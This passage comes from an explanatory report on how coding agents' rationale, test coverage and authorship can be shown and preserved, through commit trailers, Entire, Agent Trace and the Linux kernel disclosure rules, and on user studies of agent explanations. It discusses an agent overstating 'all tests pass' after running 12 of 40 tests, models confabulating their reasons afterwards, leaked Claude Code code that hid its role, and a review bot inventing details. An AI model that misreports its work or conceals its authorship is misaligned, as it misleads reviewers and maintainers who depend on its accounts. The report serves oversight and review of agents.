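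| Rationale | Whatever the closing message gives | A thinking summary | Whether the stated reason drove the edit |
| Disclosure | The century rule, as code in the diff | A question about it, if the user chose plan mode | A list of the 28 tests that didn't run |
| Citation | None in this report | The names of the three files | Links from each claim to its evidence |
| Readability | A few lines | Many more lines | – |

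The short view is the most readable, at least for sighted users, but does worst on rationale. Codex does better on rationale because it shows a reasoning summary by default, though such summaries may be inaccurate. The 2025 cloud version of Codex also did better on citation because its instructions told the model to cite terminal output. Copilot does best on disclosing its plan. On support, Antigravity's browser recordings are the strongest evidence for work on a web page, because software captures them and the reader can see the result. None of these displays compares a claim like "all tests pass" with the tests that the agent ran.

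Some of the missing information would take almost no extra computation to show. For example, the harness already has the names of the three files but leaves them out of the default view. A thinking summary takes more, because a model has to write it and the user has to wait for it.

The 28 missing tests fall between these two. No model is needed to find them, because test tools such as pytest can list a project's tests without running them. The harness could compare that list with the test output and print a line under the agent's message:

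> Tests run after the last edit: 12 of 40.

Software would produce this line, so the agent couldn't exaggerate it. It would be shorter than the four claims above it, and the user would see at once that "all tests pass" was too strong. It wouldn't work everywhere, because some projects have several test suites, some tests need a special environment, and in a large project it is often right to run only a few of the tests. The line would still be accurate in those cases, and the agent could explain in its own message why it skipped the other tests.

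## How can the reasons for a change be kept after the session ends?

A team can store the reasons with the code, as a short note in the commit message, a transcript linked to the commit, or both. A note is quick to read, but a model usually writes it after the work. A transcript records the session as it happens, but it is long and may contain secrets.

Suppose that a year after the date-test fix, a customer born in 1950 complains that the system gives 2050 as their year of birth. The maintainer who investigates never saw the session, and the log on the user's machine no longer exists. The maintainer runs `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, and finds the edit to `parse_date`. They want to know what the user asked for, who chose the cutoff and why, and which tests ran.

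### Places to keep the reasons

**Commit messages** are part of the project's history, so everyone who copies the repository gets them. A message can end with trailers, lines such as `Signed-off-by: Name` that software can read. *The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review*, by softwareguru, proposes that the agent add a "decision trace" to each message, with the goal, the decisions and rejected alternatives, the assumptions, and the risky areas.

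**Pull-request descriptions** can hold the same text, but they are stored on the hosting service, so someone who has only a copy of the repository can't read them.

**Decision records** are files in the repository that explain design choices. In *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding*, Osmani (2024) tells the agent to log what it did, why and how in `fyi.md`. softwareguru prefers the commit message for individual changes because a separate file can go out of date. If a later developer moves the cutoff without updating `fyi.md`, the file will explain a rule that no longer exists. Decision records are better suited to project-wide rules, such as how to treat every two-digit year.

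**Exported transcripts** preserve the conversation itself. SpecStory's *Your first saved session* explains that the tool saves prompts and responses as text files in the project's `.specstory/history/` folder, which a team can commit like any others. The file names give a time and a topic, so a maintainer who starts from a commit may have to find the right session by date.

**Session checkpoints** link a commit to the agent session in which the code was written. When someone commits, Entire saves the transcript, the prompts and the list of changed files on a separate branch, then adds a trailer with the checkpoint's identifier to the commit message. One session can produce several checkpoints, and Entire can also connect several sessions to one checkpoint. An experimental command, `entire why`, traces a line of code to the prompt and session that produced it.

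**Line-level attribution** records who or what wrote each line. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for such records, so that different tools can read each other's data. Each record can label a contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. For the date test, a record could identify a particular Claude model as the author of lines 41–47 of `dates.py` and link to the conversation. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules team among the specification's supporters. *Agent Trace* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, rated the specification "Assess" in April and noted that `git blame` can't show whether a person or an AI changed a line.

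Agent Trace has no standard field for the reason behind a change. Even the link to the conversation is optional, so a valid record may contain little more than "AI, lines 1–50". In Cursor's example, the link leads to Cursor's own server. A maintainer who can't open it can see which model wrote the code but not why the change was made.

### A record of the date test

This commit message for the date test follows softwareguru's template, with an added line for tests and a trailer in Entire's format:

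```
Accept two-digit years in parse_date

An agent can keep the reasons for a change in a written note. For example, after fixing a failing date test, it might record that it chose to read 00-68 as 2000-2068 and 69-99 as 1969-1999, instead of always adding 2000, because Python uses this cutoff and the user did not specify one. It would also record its assumption that no other code relies on `parse_date` to reject two-digit years, and that it read one caller, `invoices.py`. Finally, it would list birth dates before 1969 as a risk and report that it ran 12 of the 40 tests after the edit and all 12 passed.

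Entire-Checkpoint: 7c1e09b4d2a8
```

The table compares what the maintainer could learn from this message, from an Agent Trace record, and from the transcript behind the trailer.

| Question | Commit message | Agent Trace record | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an agent write these lines? | Suggested by the trailer | Yes, and which model | Yes |
| What did the user ask for? | The agent's version | Only through the link | The user's own words |
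| Who chose the cutoff? | The agent, by its own account | Only through the link | The agent, since the user never mentions one |
| Why this cutoff? | The reason the agent gives | Only through the link | Perhaps a reason, if the agent wrote one at the time |
| Which tests ran? | 12 of 40, by the agent's account | Only through the link | The command and its output |

The most useful sentence for the maintainer is "The user did not specify one." It means nobody at the company asked for this cutoff, so the maintainer can probably change it without breaking a requirement. The maintainer can also check the sentence against the user's request in the transcript. The agent's stated reason, that Python uses the same cutoff, is harder to check. Python does use it, but the agent may have copied the rule from another function and thought of Python only when it wrote the message.

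### What happens when the history changes

Git identifies each commit by a hash, a short code computed from the commit's contents and its place in the history. Developers often rebase their work, replaying their commits on top of a newer version of the project. The replayed commits get new hashes, so any record filed under an old hash no longer matches a commit in the rebased history.

Scarlett (2026) explains in *The Entire CLI* that Entire avoids this problem by storing its identifier in a trailer in the commit message instead of deriving it from the hash. The message moves with the commit, so the link can survive a rebase or an amended commit. It can also survive a squash, which combines several commits into one, but only if the trailer stays in the combined message. If a developer replaces that message with a new one-line message, the link breaks, although the transcript is still on its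 branch.

Agent Trace is more fragile. To find out who wrote line 44, a reader follows three steps:

1. Run `git blame` to find the commit that last touched the line.
2. Look up the trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range in the record that includes the line.

After a rebase, step 1 returns a new hash, so step 2 fails unless the tool has replaced the old hash in the record. The specification leaves this problem to the tools. For Jujutsu, another version-control program, the specification allows a change identifier that stays the same through a rebase.

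Later edits make the agent's changes harder to trace too. If a developer reformats `dates.py`, `git blame` shows the reformatting commit, and the maintainer has to search further back to find the agent's commit. Agent Trace can also store a hash of the lines, which lets a tool recognise them after someone moves them to another file, but changing even one character changes the hash.

The specification doesn't cover where to keep the records either. One implementation, *agent-trace CLI*, keeps them on the developer's machine and shares them through Git notes, which attach text to a commit without changing it. An ordinary clone doesn't include these notes, so a maintainer would have to know that they exist. Another tool, *agentdiff*, signs a record of the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the line ranges for each commit. The signature can reveal later tampering, but it doesn't prove that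 the record was correct when it was signed.

### Secrets, personal data and size

A transcript can contain anything that the agent read. If the date-test agent had printed a settings file to see how the tests connect to a database, the transcript could include the database password. On a public repository, anyone can read Entire's transcripts by default. Entire removes the API keys, tokens and other credentials that it detects, but describes this as "best-effort". It also warns developers not to push its temporary branches, which may hold unredacted data.

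Personal data is also a problem. If the tests used real customers' names and birth dates, a filter for credentials would probably leave them in because they don't look like passwords. Deleting them later is hard, since other people may already have copied the repository.

Teams can reduce the exposure by sending Entire's checkpoints to a separate private repository. Entire normally ignores this setting if a contributor inherited it by copying someone else's project, so that their sessions don't go to the original owners. According to SpecStory's *Troubleshooting*, its command-line tool uploads sessions to the company's cloud service whenever the user is logged in, unless they turn this off.

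Transcripts also take up far more room than notes. A session with 50 tool calls that each add 4,000 characters to the transcript would take up 0.2 MB, and 5,000 such sessions would take up 1 GB before compression. Five thousand commit messages like the one above would take up roughly 2 MB. A separate repository for transcripts would also spare developers from downloading them with the code.

### Was the reason written at the time?

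| Record | Who writes it, and when |
|---|---|
| Commit message or pull-request description | Usually the model, after the edit |
| Decision log such as `fyi.md` | The model, during the work or after it |
| SpecStory or Entire transcript | Software copies the conversation as it happens |
| Entire summary | A model, at the commit, if the team turns this on |
| Agent Trace record | Software, when it records the change |

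softwareguru recommends generating the decision trace with a single model call at the commit, but warns that an agent describing its own reasoning afterwards can "confabulate or sanitize". Entire's optional summaries could have the same weakness, since a model writes them from the session to describe its intent, outcome and open questions. Osmani likewise tells developers to check the log regularly instead of trusting it.

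softwareguru's preferred solution is to capture decisions during the session and assemble the trace from them, but most coding agents don't support this yet. EPISTEME's journal, which saves a declared reason before each command, shows one way to do it. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a common format that joins the attribution of files to a record of the session, with separate entries for messages, tool calls and reasoning.

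None of these formats can recover reasoning that the harness never received, and a reason recorded at the time can still be wrong about why the agent made the edit. But the date-test transcript would at least show the maintainer that the agent had read the old comment, even if the commit message mentions only the failing test.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

Some projects require contributors to say that they used AI. In early 2026, the Linux kernel project began asking them to add an `Assisted-by` trailer with the agent's name and model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened this to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information.

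Jeff Layton of Red Hat wanted to remove the tag altogether, partly because many people didn't use it. Layton (2026) quotes a reply from senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who didn't care which name people used but wanted to know when someone was using a language model so that he could take it into account in his review.

Reviewers could infer almost nothing from a missing AI-use tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash if they followed it.

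On 8 October 2026, the Linux kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the tag, which the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document had still required in September. The requirement was gone by early November. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that people learn from a rule what the project expects, even if some break it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, answered that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. Kroah-Hartman had also come to support removing the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

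Under the Linux kernel's current rules, an agent must not add the `Signed-off-by` line, because only a person can legally certify that they have the right to submit the code. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also asks contributors to say which tools they used, which parts of the contribution those tools affected, and how they tested the result. If most of the code came from a few prompts, they should include those prompts. For a longer session, they should summarise the prompts instead.

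These details would help a later maintainer more than a tag that says only "LLM". Torvalds gave them for a recent series of changes, stating that Claude Code had produced the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the description under his direction. But the maintainers suggested putting such information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a series of changes. A person with only the repository won't see it unless someone copies it into the commit history.

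Some projects are stricter. The Russian article *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026) reports that System76 has banned AI content from its COSMIC desktop and the operating system NetBSD has banned AI-written code since 2024. A ban has the same problem as the tag, because reviewers can't reliably tell who used an agent.

### Code that hid Claude Code's role

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. In it, developers found code designed to remove Anthropic-specific names, including "Claude Code", from work in public repositories. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, removing these names made the work look as though a person had written all of it.

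Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, found that this feature could be forced on but not off. He thought hiding internal codenames was reasonable, but added, "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing." The magazine asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply.

The leak shows that the feature existed, but not how often it ran or for which users. It can't have been active in every session, because Claude Code normally adds a line crediting itself as co-author. Even so, a maintainer who finds no such line can't conclude that a person wrote the code. A provenance record kept by separate software would be better evidence, if the developer had installed it.

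### Do generated descriptions waste reviewers' time?

Asking agents for more explanation could make reviewers' work harder. A model can write, in seconds, three pages about a one-line fix, and a person then has to read them and work out which parts are true. According to the kernel's rules, maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". Tabba (2026) describes a similar problem in *Citation Needed* with a bot that reviews kernel changes. The bot sometimes invents a technical detail close enough to the truth that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it.

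One way to keep the commit message short is to store the long record elsewhere. Entire adds only a trailer to the message and keeps the transcript on its own branch for anyone who needs it. softwareguru's template limits the message to a few fixed headings, though an agent could still write too much under each.

Scarlett, who writes for Entire, goes further and proposes "intent review" for changes that are too large to read line by line. The reviewer would start with the prompt, the session history and the main decisions, then choose which code to examine closely. In the date test, the prompt mentions a failing test but no century, so a reviewer might check the cutoff first. But a persuasive account could steer the reviewer away from the faulty lines. Scarlett presents this as a direction for the product and gives no evidence that it catches more errors.

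The kernel's guidelines put more of the burden on contributors. People should not submit changes they can't understand and defend, and maintainers may reject such work without a detailed review. Under the rules for agents that find and fix bugs, an agent must provide a test that reproduces any nontrivial bug or state explicitly that it couldn't produce one. It must also say if it couldn't build or test the fix. That usually takes one sentence, and it can keep a maintainer from assuming that someone has already built and tested the fix.

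## Do explanations help developers judge an agent's work?

Explanations can help people work out why an agent failed and make them less attached to its first answer. There is much less evidence that explanations help developers notice faults in work that looks finished. Many studies measure whether developers like an explanation, but people can like one that misleads them.

Researchers measure at least four different outcomes:

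| Outcome | Question | In the date test |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Does the user find the explanation useful or trustworthy? | The user thinks the report is clear |
| Understanding | Can the user explain the change correctly? | The user knows what `parse_date` does with "68" |
| Finding errors | Does the user notice faults they would otherwise miss? | The user notices that 28 tests never ran |
| Appropriate reliance | Does the user accept good work and reject or check bad work? | The user runs the other tests before merging |

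Users would probably like the original date-test report because it is short, clear and confident. But it does little to help them find errors, because it omits the fact that most of the tests never ran. A user could also understand exactly how the new code reads two-digit years and still merge it without running those tests.

### Reading the trace after something goes wrong

In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) asked software engineers about the reasoning traces that coding agents display. They received 36 survey responses, 26 from a large technology company and 10 from a university, and interviewed four of the respondents. The survey asked about past experience and showed each person one example from Cline, with a request, the agent's trace and its final answer, but nobody judged a trace while doing their own work. The examples imitated Cline's plan mode, in which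 the agent can read code but not change it.

Respondents valued the trace as a way to see and question the agent's reasoning, but many found it too long. "I get too lazy to read everything," one wrote. Others ran into unfamiliar jargon or reasoning that kept returning to the same points, and one interviewee said the agent seemed to be talking to itself. Some turned reasoning on because it improved the answer, but ignored the trace completely and judged the answer themselves.

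Engineers turned to the trace mainly when the output was wrong or missing. One interviewee said it got in the way when the output was correct and became important when the output had errors. This is a sensible way to diagnose a fault, but they have to discover the fault some other way first. A date-test user who reads "All tests pass" has no reason to open the trace. However, some of the Claude Code users who complained about hidden thinking had been reading the thinking during the run so that they could interrupt the agent early.

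Catalan and colleagues suggest showing a short summary first, with the full reasoning on demand, and linking passages of the trace to the resulting code. They have sketched this interface but not tested it. Only 7 of the 36 respondents wanted diagrams for the text of the trace, and 3 for the code in it, which was fewer than the researchers had expected.

### What developers understand after the agent finishes

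Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, measured understanding directly. They gave ten experienced developers an unfamiliar application for tracking golf competitions and asked them to use GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add a multi-part form. The sessions lasted up to two hours and 15 minutes, and 136 automated tests measured progress across six tasks. After each task, the developers explained how they had approached it and how their code worked. Three language models graded the explanations of the first two tasks, for a total of up to 14 points.

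Eight of the ten were in the upper half of the group on both test results and understanding, or in the lower half on both. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored 0 for understanding, and admitted, "I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

The five developers who understood more spent a larger share of the session watching the agent work than the other five did, a difference of 16 percentage points. They also asked it to check its own work in a smaller share of their prompts, 15.2% compared with 21.9%. Watching may have helped them understand the code, or developers who wanted to understand it may have watched more. With ten people, either pattern could also be due to chance.

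Qiao and colleagues didn't vary the explanations, so they can't say whether a better report would have helped the developer who scored 0. But their results show that a developer can deliver working code while knowing almost nothing about it. If a colleague asked about the change, that developer could only repeat what the agent had reported.

### Explaining a known failure

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports the largest gains, in a test of explanations of failed runs. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) An agent based on GPT-4 attempted short programming problems 87 times and failed 32 times. A second system sorted each failure into a category, then produced a diagram of the run, a written explanation of the cause, and recommended fixes.

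Ten software developers and ten people in non-engineering jobs, such as product management and design, took part. Each saw three failures: one as a raw trace, one as a trace with an explanation from a general chatbot of their choice, and one as Joshi's structured report.

| Measure | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to understand, developers | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
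| Accuracy on the cause, developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Accuracy on the cause, others | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Quality of proposed fix (1–5), developers | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Confidence (1–7), developers | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

These differences are large, but participants knew from the start that the agent had failed. They had to find the cause, which is easier than noticing that a confidently worded report is wrong. The structured report also recommended fixes, so participants could do well on that measure by repeating them.

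The failures were also unusual. In 18 of the 32 failures, the agent ran out of steps, and Joshi had deliberately set low limits in some runs, as low as one step. A developer using a commercial agent is more likely to face a finished change with a hidden fault.

The system put 6 of the 32 failures in the wrong category. Joshi doesn't report how well people did when they read a wrong explanation. If their confidence stayed near 6 out of 7, the wrong explanation would have misled them more than the raw trace. The paper is also inconsistent, attributing 43.8% of failures to planning in one place and listing only one planning failure out of 32 in another. The results are promising, but another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on its numbers.

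### Showing decisions that the user didn't make

Users can't evaluate a choice they don't know about, such as the cutoff for two-digit years. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a side panel called Sidecar that points out such choices while the agent is working. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, first interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten of them often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder. But most found the trace hard to follow.

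In Sidecar, a small, fast model reads the agent's trace and code as they appear. It lists decisions that the user's request left open, each with a link to the evidence, and suggests ideas to explore. For the date test, it might show "Reads 00–68 as 2000–2068" with the relevant lines of code. Users can ask Sidecar questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

Sixteen people tried two tasks each, one with Sidecar and one without. Eight made short videos, and the other eight built small web tools with Antigravity, Google's coding agent. Half of the study therefore applies directly to coding.

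| Measure (median ratings from 1 to 7) | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Felt involved in what the agent was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants said the panel had helped them spot an unwanted decision during the run. One said that without the panel, they hadn't understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface. These accounts suggest that showing decisions can help people catch mistakes early. But Pu and colleagues didn't count the errors people found or missed in either condition, or compare the quality of the finished work.

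Mental demand doubled, partly because participants had to relate each suggestion to the agent's work. Some suggestions were also at the wrong level. For example, a designer who didn't code got a card about an algorithm but wanted to know where the agent had found its spacing and font. Many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main chat, so they may not notice a decision that the small model misses.

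### Showing paths that the agent didn't take

A user may accept a decision because they can't think of an alternative. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested a display that shows what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In their example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state, and the price it finds is correct only if they do.

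For the date test, such a display could look like this:

| Rule for two-digit years | "50" becomes | "10" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Python's cutoff (the agent's choice) | 2050 | 2010 |
| Always add 1900 | 1950 | 1910 |
| Latest year that isn't in the future | 1950 | 2010 |

A user whose database holds birth dates would see the problem in the first row without reading any code.

The experiment at the University of Washington used data analysis instead of software development. Its 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. They stated their belief about a question, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, before and after seeing either one analysis or several. An AI agent wrote the code for every analysis, but followed specifications that human experts had prepared.

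The main measure was how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

If someone starts with a belief of 0, sees a result of 2.0 and ends at 1.6, they have given that result a weight of 0.8. When participants saw several analyses, the average weight fell by 0.28, so the same person would end at about 1.04. Participants' final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the possible results.

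People rarely came up with alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only 6 of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis, and another 10 suggested a change in general terms.

People took about 138 seconds longer to review the display and rated the task as more difficult, but two thirds still preferred it. Going from three analyses to nine made less difference, and the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether it helped.

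The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately gave people who saw only one result the lowest or highest one available, whereas an agent's result would often be nearer the middle. The questions had no single right answer, so the study measured whether people avoided an extreme conclusion, not whether they reached a correct one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't measure how much computing it took to produce the alternatives. A coding agent might have to write and run several versions of a change, and would need a way to leave out the ones that don't work.

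### CopilotLens and process-oriented explanation

Two other proposals explain more of the agent's process, but neither has a published user study.

*Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CopilotLens, which adds two levels of explanation to the open-source agent Kilo Code. It starts after the agent finishes. The first level summarises what changed in each file and links to the code. The second level, shown on request, names the parts of the codebase that probably influenced a change and the coding conventions it follows. It can also suggest other ways to write the code.

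CopilotLens infers these reasons from the finished code so that it can work with any model, which makes its account of the agent's "thought process" a guess. For the date test, it might find a similar cutoff in a file that the agent never opened and present it as an influence. A reader could catch that mistake by checking the trajectory to see whether the agent opened the file. The alternatives may be more useful because they help the user evaluate the code regardless of what influenced the agent. Ye and colleagues planned to evaluate the tool later.

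*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) proposes process-oriented explanation, which aims to catch changes that work but break the design of the wider system. It has three parts:

- The developer writes the project's design rules in a form that software can read.
- The harness records the agent's reasoning and tool calls.
- Software turns the record into a graph of linked steps and flags any step that conflicts with a rule.

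In the paper's example, a web application must send every database request through one module. A user asks the agent to speed up the product catalogue. The agent adds a cache, a store of recent results, but fills it by querying the database directly. The tests pass and the catalogue is faster. The agent's trace includes its plan to query the database directly "for lower latency", so the software can flag the step before the change goes in.

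This works only if the agent writes down what it is about to do, and traces are often incomplete. In this example, though, software could check the code itself for database queries outside the permitted module. The written reason would then help the developer decide whether the agent had misunderstood the rule or chosen to ignore it.

*Beyond the 'Diff'* also proposes measuring whether reviewers can reconstruct the agent's main steps themselves. This would test understanding instead of assuming that reviewers who opened the graph understood it. The paper predicts that the framework will give professional developers more context without adding to their review work. The results for Sidecar and the path maps make that doubtful, since people worked harder with both.

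### When a fluent explanation makes bad work convincing

The main objection to giving developers more explanations is that a fluent one can make them trust work that is wrong. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with AI decision aids, in which explanations could make people rely on the AI more, whether or not it was right. Those experiments weren't about coding agents, but the risk seems real for them too, because an agent can write a persuasive explanation for a faulty change as easily as for a good one.

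*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an online experiment in which 34 people decided whether to accept or reject code changes with advice from an AI reviewer. The advice came with no explanation, a moderate one or an elaborate one. Participants trusted the tool more as the explanations became fuller, but they followed its advice most often when the explanation was moderate and rejected it more often when the explanation was elaborate.

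The elaborate version may have given people more to disagree with. Rejecting the advice was a mistake only if the advice was good. The experiment didn't compare correct advice with flawed advice, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell the two apart. It does show that higher trust ratings don't necessarily mean that developers accept more of what the AI recommends.

Developers also accept faulty suggestions without much persuasion. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted insecure code into ChatGPT's answers. Developers often trusted suggestions such as using MD5, an outdated algorithm with known security weaknesses, and didn't check the output properly. Security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code.

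That last result supports the best reply to the objection, which is to design explanations that help people check the work. A general account of why the code is good gives readers little to test, so it helps them less than a warning that points to a specific weakness. Ye and colleagues cite 2023 research in which explanations that made the AI's mistakes more obvious were particularly effective at reducing over-reliance. Catalan and colleagues cite an education study in which interactive displays of a model's mathematical reasoning helped people find its errors faster.

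Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, this reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. The date-test agent could ask "Which year should '50' mean?" before revealing its cutoff. A user who answers "1950" would immediately notice that the code uses a different year. As with other interruptions, the agent would have to save such questions for the few choices that matter most.

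The same paper describes a study of 22 professional analysts who checked AI-generated analyses. They first looked at what the tool had done, and didn't ask whether the results made sense unless something seemed wrong. A smooth description of the procedure could therefore lead them to stop checking too early. An explanation designed to help people check the work would include, near the top, results that could reveal a problem, such as "12 of 40 tests ran" or a birth year of 2050.

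### How to test the objection

The table sorts the user studies by what they measured.

| Study | Liking | Understanding | Finding errors | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Qiao and colleagues | No | Yes, but compared no explanations | No | No |
| Joshi | Confidence and preference | Cause of a known failure | No | No |
| Pu and colleagues | Yes | Self-ratings only | Participants' accounts only | No |
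| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Preference | No | No | Weight on extreme results |
| *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI* | Trust | No | No | Agreement with the AI, not whether it was right |

A proper test of reliance has to include both good and bad work. Suppose developers review 20 changes, of which 10 are sound and 10 faulty, with three kinds of report. These numbers are invented:

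| Report | Sound changes accepted | Faulty changes accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 5 | 13 of 20 |
| Fluent explanation | 10 | 9 | 11 of 20 |
| Explanation that lists unrun checks | 8 | 2 | 16 of 20 |

Across both correct and faulty code changes, the fluent explanation was worse than no explanation. It would have looked best if the study had used only the correct changes.

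*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI* suggests an experiment of this kind, with three levels of explanation and both correct and flawed advice. It would need more than the paper's 34 participants, since splitting them among the six combinations would leave fewer than six people in each if each person saw only one.

Such an experiment should also control for how long developers spend checking the change. In the path-map study, people who saw several analyses spent over two minutes longer on them, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. One group of developers could get the ordinary report and be told to spend two extra minutes checking the change. If they caught as many faults as the group with the better explanation, the extra time alone could account for the improvement.
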